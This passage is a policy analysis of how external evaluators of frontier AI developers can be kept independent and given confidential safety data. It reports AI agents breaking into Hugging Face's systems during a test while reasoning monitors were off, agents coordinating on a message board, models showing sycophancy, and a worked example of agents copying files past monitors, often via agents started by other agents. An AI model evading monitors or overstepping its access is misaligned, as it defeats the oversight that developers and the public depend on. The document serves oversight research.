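CNA's report names no auditors and gives no test for deciding whether one is external enough. Anthropic might count METR or Faculty as external enough, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has announced this. Six companies now have four weeks to hire auditors from a small pool, so some may well choose the same one. A hurried developer will probably check whether an auditor has ties to the developer, since outsiders will ask about that first. It also needs to know which of its competitors the auditor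 works for.

### Should any tie disqualify an evaluator?

The simplest rule would exclude everyone with a tie to any developer. It would protect both the findings and the data, and nobody would have to judge whether a particular shareholding or friendship mattered. But many people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer, and many still own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Some of Brundage's coauthors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that might lose staff under a strict rule, but the shortage is plausible.

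Protecting a developer's confidential data requires a wider ban on share ownership than preventing leniency does, because the ban must also cover shares in competitors. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators, and a different 15 own shares in each of four developers. Banning shares only in the developer being audited leaves 85 evaluators for each audit. Extending the ban to competitors leaves the same 40 for all four audits. More of them would then see several developers' secrets, which the wider ban is supposed to prevent.

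Selling the shares would solve the problem for some people, but many frontier developers are private companies, and their former employees may not be able to sell at short notice.

Brundage and colleagues would instead give people with ties to a developer smaller roles. A recent employee could work on one narrow technical question as a subcontractor, under a lead auditor with no shares in the company. The subcontractor might do the real work while the lead auditor only appears to be in charge, so they suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

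A lead auditor's oversight of subcontractors deals better with biased findings than with leaks. The lead can correct a subcontractor's biased analysis but can't make the subcontractor forget the audited developer's safeguard design. The lead should therefore keep subcontractors with ties to a competing developer away from confidential files, as a self-regulatory body should with staff on loan.

Another approach is to change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers put money into a common fund, starting with a contribution through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator would then have less reason to please any one developer. But if the developers ran the fund together, they could still favour evaluators that went easy on all of them. The fund also wouldn't address evaluators'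 shares in developers, their future jobs with them, or what they remember from earlier work.

### Making insurers the assessors

The Institute for Law and AI doubts that licensing evaluators is enough. Several US proposals, including the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, would have developers hire licensed private organisations to evaluate them. Under most of these proposals, developers would choose and pay their own evaluators, which would give the evaluators a reason to be lenient. The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk would lose money by understating it.

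Suppose an auditor charges a developer $5 million a year. It keeps the fee whether or not its assessment is right, though a serious mistake may damage its reputation. Ignoring other costs, an insurer that charges $5 million for $500 million of cover breaks even if the chance of a full claim is 1% a year. If the real chance is 2%, it should expect to lose $5 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to look hard for problems the developer would prefer to hide.

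This incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If an accident caused $50 billion of harm, the same insurer would pay only 1% of it, and would have little financial reason to treat that accident differently from one that caused $500 million of harm. Insurers also have few past disasters to help them estimate the chance of the next one, and some may not want to offer this coverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

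Insurers would also need to be checked for ties to developers. An insurer may own shares in a developer, and would probably hire its technical experts from the same small pool as everyone else. If it covered several developers, it would hold confidential safety data from all of them and would have to use that data to set premiums. A strict limit on data use would forbid this, so the limit would need an exception that let the insurer use a developer's data to set that developer's own premium, but not to advise a competitor or decide which developers' shares to buy.

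## Handling a request for a rival developer's confidential safety data

A developer that knows who owns an evaluator still has to decide what to give it. Refusing everything would leave outsiders with only the developer's word that its models are safe, while agreeing to everything could let an evaluator with a tie to a competitor pass on months of research. Most requests cover several items, some far more revealing than others, so the developer should decide on each item separately.

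The table below lists five items an evaluator might ask for. Two concern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, often inside the developer's systems.

| Item requested | What it shows about safety | What it tells a competitor | A less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | How well the model does dangerous tasks, and how often it refuses them | How capable the model is and, before release, how close it may be to launch | Whether the score is above or below an agreed threshold |
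| Incident reports | Which controls failed, and how long staff took to notice | What the developer uses its agents for, and which customers may be unhappy | The same reports without the names of customers and products |
| Safeguard designs | Whether the protections could stop a determined attacker | Methods worth copying | The results of an attack by independent testers |
| Monitoring coverage | How much of its agents' activity the developer checks | How much of its work the developer has automated | A percentage for each kind of risky activity |
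| Access to an unreleased model | Whether the developer's own test results hold up | What the model can do, plus answers that could help train a rival model | Tests that the developer runs while an independent observer watches |

For each item, the developer can work through six questions in order:

1. Does the evaluator need it to answer a specific safety question?
2. Would a public model, a summary or a neutral intermediary do instead?
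3. Which people will see it?
4. What may they take off the premises?
5. Who decides what to publish?
6. If the developer refuses, to whom must it explain why, and who can overrule it?

The order saves work. If a public model can answer the question, for instance, nobody has to negotiate over laptops and notes.

### Tying each request to a question

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for an answer. An oversight body would then decide whether each request was proportionate to the question and the risk. EU law already requires something similar of researchers who want data from large online platforms.

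A plan makes unnecessary requests easier to spot. An evaluator testing whether a model refuses to help build a weapon needs the model's answers but not its launch date. If a test turns up something unexpected, the evaluator may have good reason to ask for more. Kalkar and colleagues would allow this as long as the evaluator recorded its reasons and reported the resulting findings separately from the planned ones.

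Extra requests need particular care when the evaluator has a tie to a competitor, because small disclosures add up. If an evaluator asks for one test score in March, another in May and a third in July, each score looks harmless, but together they show how fast the developer's next model is improving.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic learned from public models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models while exchanging very little confidential data. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their reports on the same day in August.

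Both companies accessed the models through the paid public interface for outside programmers. Each also relaxed some of its safety filters for the other, so that the tests would show how the model itself behaved. They exchanged results before publication to catch serious misunderstandings.

Anthropic used an automated tester, based on Claude, to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Anthropic found none of them egregiously misaligned, though all did something worrying in at least some tests. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests but was somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users too readily.

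The companies kept their most sensitive material out of the exercise. Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, and could not run tests that depended on reading the models' private reasoning. The exercise also did not cover how either company monitored its own use of AI.

Anthropic's results also show that a competitor can be an unreliable judge unintentionally. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and some tests made OpenAI's models use software through an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of conversations. A Claude model scored the results, although it usually had no information about which model it was scoring. Bowman and colleagues therefore reported broad impressions instead of precise comparisons.

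They expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, partly because they take so much organising. Publishing the tests can reach more developers. It also protects confidential data well, because developers run the tests on their own models and no outsider needs access. But a developer testing itself could train its model on the questions or report only its best attempt. An observer who brought new questions on the day would make both harder.

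### Summaries and neutral intermediaries

Access to public models isn't enough to answer every safety question, such as whether a developer's staff would notice if one of its agents misbehaved. The developer could offer a summary, but an accurate summary can still mislead.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic, according to Charnock and colleagues. But the monitors that read agents' written reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the break-in. An evaluator who had seen only that percentage would have had no reason to worry about those tests.

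An intermediary can examine the details behind the percentage without showing them to a competitor. The closest precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information. They answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their own use of AI and how they monitored it. The developers did not have to show one another their answers, and METR could publish without their approval. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

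An intermediary needs the same checks and access limits as any other evaluator. The developer should also forbid it from passing data to an evaluator with ties to a rival.

### Two evaluations inside developers

Some questions require an evaluator to work inside the company. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including a bug that left some agents' work unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than 24 hours. METR said one weakness would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for this kind of access.

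METR returned to embedded work that summer, after the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one added by OpenAI. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

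The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems either, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The visit had been planned for two days, but after METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some it had already supplied.

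This arrangement kept outsiders away from most of OpenAI's systems, but it also let OpenAI choose the evidence. The agents had left messages for one another on an improvised message board, so METR checked the selection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators can use this method if they have two records of the same events, such as a list of security alerts and a folder of incident reports.

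In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Protections when the evaluator has a tie to a rival

Charnock and colleagues propose a long list of protections for embedded evaluations, many borrowed from banking, nuclear power and patent lawsuits. In a patent case, for example, experts may have to read a company's source code on its secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies removed.

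Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an outside evaluator could in some ways be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. This is plausible for an independent evaluator, but staff at an evaluator partly owned by a competitor could pass on what they learn without changing jobs. Charnock and colleagues discuss evaluators in general, and the judgements in the right-hand column below are not theirs.

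| Proposed protection | Does it still work if a rival owns part of the evaluator? |
|---|---|
| Access limited to what the task requires | Yes, because people can't pass on what they never saw |
| Company laptops and a ban on taking copies away | Partly, because the files stay inside but memories don't |
| Escorts and activity logs | Partly, because they discourage snooping but can't reveal a later conversation |
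| Checks on notes before they leave the building | Partly, because the checker may miss a detail that a rival would value |
| Confidentiality agreements | Weakly, because a breach is hard to prove and the evaluator's owner may benefit from it |
| Cooling-off periods before joining a competitor | Hardly at all, because the tie already exists |
| Redaction of the published report | No, because the evaluator has already read the original |

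Restricting who sees which data is the only protection that works fully, so the developer should put most of its effort there. If the evaluation question requires wide access, an evaluator with a tie to a rival is the wrong choice, however secure its laptops are.

Developers have discussed two further measures, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). One would have a developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work. Observers could stop an evaluator from looking into unrelated projects, but other employees might speak less frankly in front of a colleague. The other measure would prevent an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help with an independent evaluator such as METR, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator's owner from asking its staff what they had seen.

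### Who decides what to publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish all its safety information itself because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and conclusions.

How freely evaluators can publish has been harder to settle. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators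 could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

For example, in METR's investigation at OpenAI, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

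That statement is valuable because readers can't judge a redaction they don't know about. Charnock and colleagues would make such statements standard. They would also limit redactions to defined kinds of sensitive information, so that a developer couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing.

When an evaluator has a tie to a rival, publishing a test result can be safer than reporting it privately, because everyone learns it on the same day and the rival gets no head start. The main exception is a weakness that attackers could exploit, which the developer should have time to fix before publication.

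### Antitrust limits on sharing

US antitrust law limits what developers can share, even if they trust one another completely. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can be part of such an agreement or evidence of one. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told one another their latest prices on request, although they had not agreed on what to charge.

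Competitors can sometimes exchange information legally. Courts consider the kind of information, how recent and specific it was, and how few companies compete in the market. For frontier developers, the riskiest subjects are therefore probably prices, customers, launch dates and plans for training new models. A developer that knows no competitor will launch before September has less reason to cut its prices in June. Sharing information about a flaw that affects everyone's models is much less risky, because fixing it doesn't reduce competition.

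The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. The agreement seems to reduce antitrust risk mainly by limiting what members share to these subjects rather than commercial plans. Capabilities are the hardest of the three to separate from those plans. If a developer warns the others that its next model can find software flaws much better than any existing one, it also tells them something about a future product. It could instead describe the threat and how to defend against it, without saying which model had the ability or when it would be available.

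The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic probably carried little antitrust risk, because any customer could already buy access to the models. Unreleased models would have needed more care. Companies that plan to merge face a similar problem, because they remain competitors until the deal closes. They put sensitive information in a "clean room", an isolated space or computer system that logs access and prevents anyone from taking material away. Developers could also use a clean room and staff it with independent people.

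An intermediary reduces the antitrust risk only if it keeps each competitor's information from the others. If it tells developer A about B's launch plans and B about A's, a court might decide that the developers used it to coordinate. But when an independent evaluator doesn't share a developer's data with anyone else, competitors exchange nothing, so the developer has little antitrust reason to refuse to provide it.

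### When confidentiality is an excuse

As with SAFA's audits, outsiders can't easily judge a refusal on grounds of confidentiality, whether the developer cites antitrust law, trade secrets, hackers or an evaluator's ties. A person familiar with the developers' past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets and safety information overlap. For instance, how a monitor works may be a trade secret, but an evaluator may need to know it to find out whether an agent could fool the monitor.

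Developers may worry more about lawsuits than about competitors. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. They note that a developer takes on this legal risk only if it invites evaluators in. The concern is legitimate, but it doesn't justify keeping the records from the evaluator. Advance notice of legal demands, as suggested for SAFA, would help to address it.

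Secrecy rules can also discourage staff from speaking. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A developer can reduce this fear by giving its staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators, and by letting evaluators see it.

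Evaluators have their own reasons to accept a developer's secrecy. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that it was aware during the OpenAI investigation that a harsh process might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. This awareness affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

The best test of a refusal is whether the developer offers another way to answer the question. Kalkar and colleagues would require a company that objects to a request to propose an alternative. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Charnock and colleagues would presume access and require the developer to give a specific reason for each refusal. "Commercially sensitive" is too vague, but a developer might say, "This file shows when we will launch our next model, and your owner sells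 a competing one." The two sides could then solve the problem by removing the date or sending someone else.

Charnock and colleagues propose taking serious or unresolved safety concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the developer's board or another oversight body, and in extreme cases to the government. An arbitrator is better for disputes over access, because the board has an interest in protecting the company's reputation as well as its secrets. The arbitrator should have no ties to the developer or to the evaluator's owner.

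A pattern of refusals can reveal more than any single refusal. Suppose a report contains 60 findings, 15 of them unfavourable, and the developer redacts 9 of the 15 (60%) but only 3 of the other 45 (about 7%). This looks suspicious, though details of weaknesses are more useful to attackers than details of strengths. A developer can defend redacting how to exploit a weakness but not the fact that it exists, so the arbitrator should check which of these the redactions hide.

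Withholding evidence must also leave the developer worse off. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a full review would find a serious flaw. If customers treat "not assessed" as a pass, the developer does better by withholding evidence. If they treat it as a failure, the developer has a 60% chance of gaining by cooperating and little to lose. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be able to conclude that they didn't have enough evidence, and to publish what they couldn't assess and why.

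Missing evidence isn't always a sign of bad faith. Kalkar and colleagues describe a state auditor in Michigan who asked the unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data and couldn't supply it completely or on time. An evaluator should report such a gap the same way it reports a refusal, because in both cases nobody has checked whether the system is safe, but it should say which one occurred.

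### One request from start to finish

Suppose developer A owns 30% of an evaluator. A bank has hired the evaluator to find out whether developer B would notice if one of its agents tried to copy files out of the company. The evaluator asks B for:

- the test scores of its next model
- all 400 of its incident reports from the past year
- the design of its protections against biological misuse
- its monitoring coverage
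- two weeks' access to its next model

B first compares the list with the bank's question. It refuses the test scores and the biological protections because they are unrelated to the question. By its own count, only 60 of the incident reports involve agents. B also questions the need for its next model, but the evaluator points out that B's agents already run on that model, and B accepts that someone will have to test them.

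The evaluator can't use a public model to check how B monitors its own agents, so B offers a summary in which it reports monitoring 97% of their tasks. The evaluator objects, with good reason. Suppose the agents carry out a million tasks a month, so 30,000 go unmonitored. If 20,000 of the million involve sensitive files and 12,000 of those go unmonitored, B would miss 60% of the tasks that matter most. B agrees that someone should look at the system, but not a company that A partly owns. It proposes a non-profit with no ties to any developer, and the bank agrees.

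Two of the non-profit's employees may see the monitoring system and the incident reports, with customers' names removed. Nobody from the evaluator or A may see either. The evaluator still contributes its expertise by writing 200 tests in which an agent tries to copy files. The non-profit keeps the tests secret from B until it runs them on B's premises.

The non-profit's employees use B's laptops, and B checks their notes for launch dates and customers' names before the notes leave the building. B's monitors catch 172 of the 200 attempts, or 86%. Of the 28 they miss, 21 involve agents that other agents had started. If the non-profit told the evaluator the result of each test, A could learn which tricks got past B's monitors. The non-profit therefore releases only the total and, once B has fixed the problem, the general cause of most of the failures.

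The non-profit writes the report, and B has ten working days to ask for redactions. B asks it to remove the 86% figure. The non-profit refuses because the figure, though embarrassing, doesn't help anyone get past the monitors. It agrees to leave out the number of tasks that B's agents carry out, because that number would show competitors how much of its work B has automated. The non-profit notes the omission in the report and states that it doesn't affect the conclusion.

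B has explained each of its refusals in writing, and the evaluator accepts all but one. It still wants to read the incident reports itself, because it doesn't trust B to decide which ones involve agents. The arbitrator named in the contract rules that A's 30% stake is a good reason to keep the reports from the evaluator, but that B shouldn't make the selection. The non-profit goes through all 400 reports on B's premises and finds seven more that involve agents, including one that B's staff took nine days to notice.

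The non-profit adds the delay to its report and publishes it. The bank learns how often B's monitors work, the usual reason they fail, and how slowly B reacted in one case. It also learns that nobody assessed B's protections against biological misuse. A learns the same things on the same day, but never sees the incident reports or the model.
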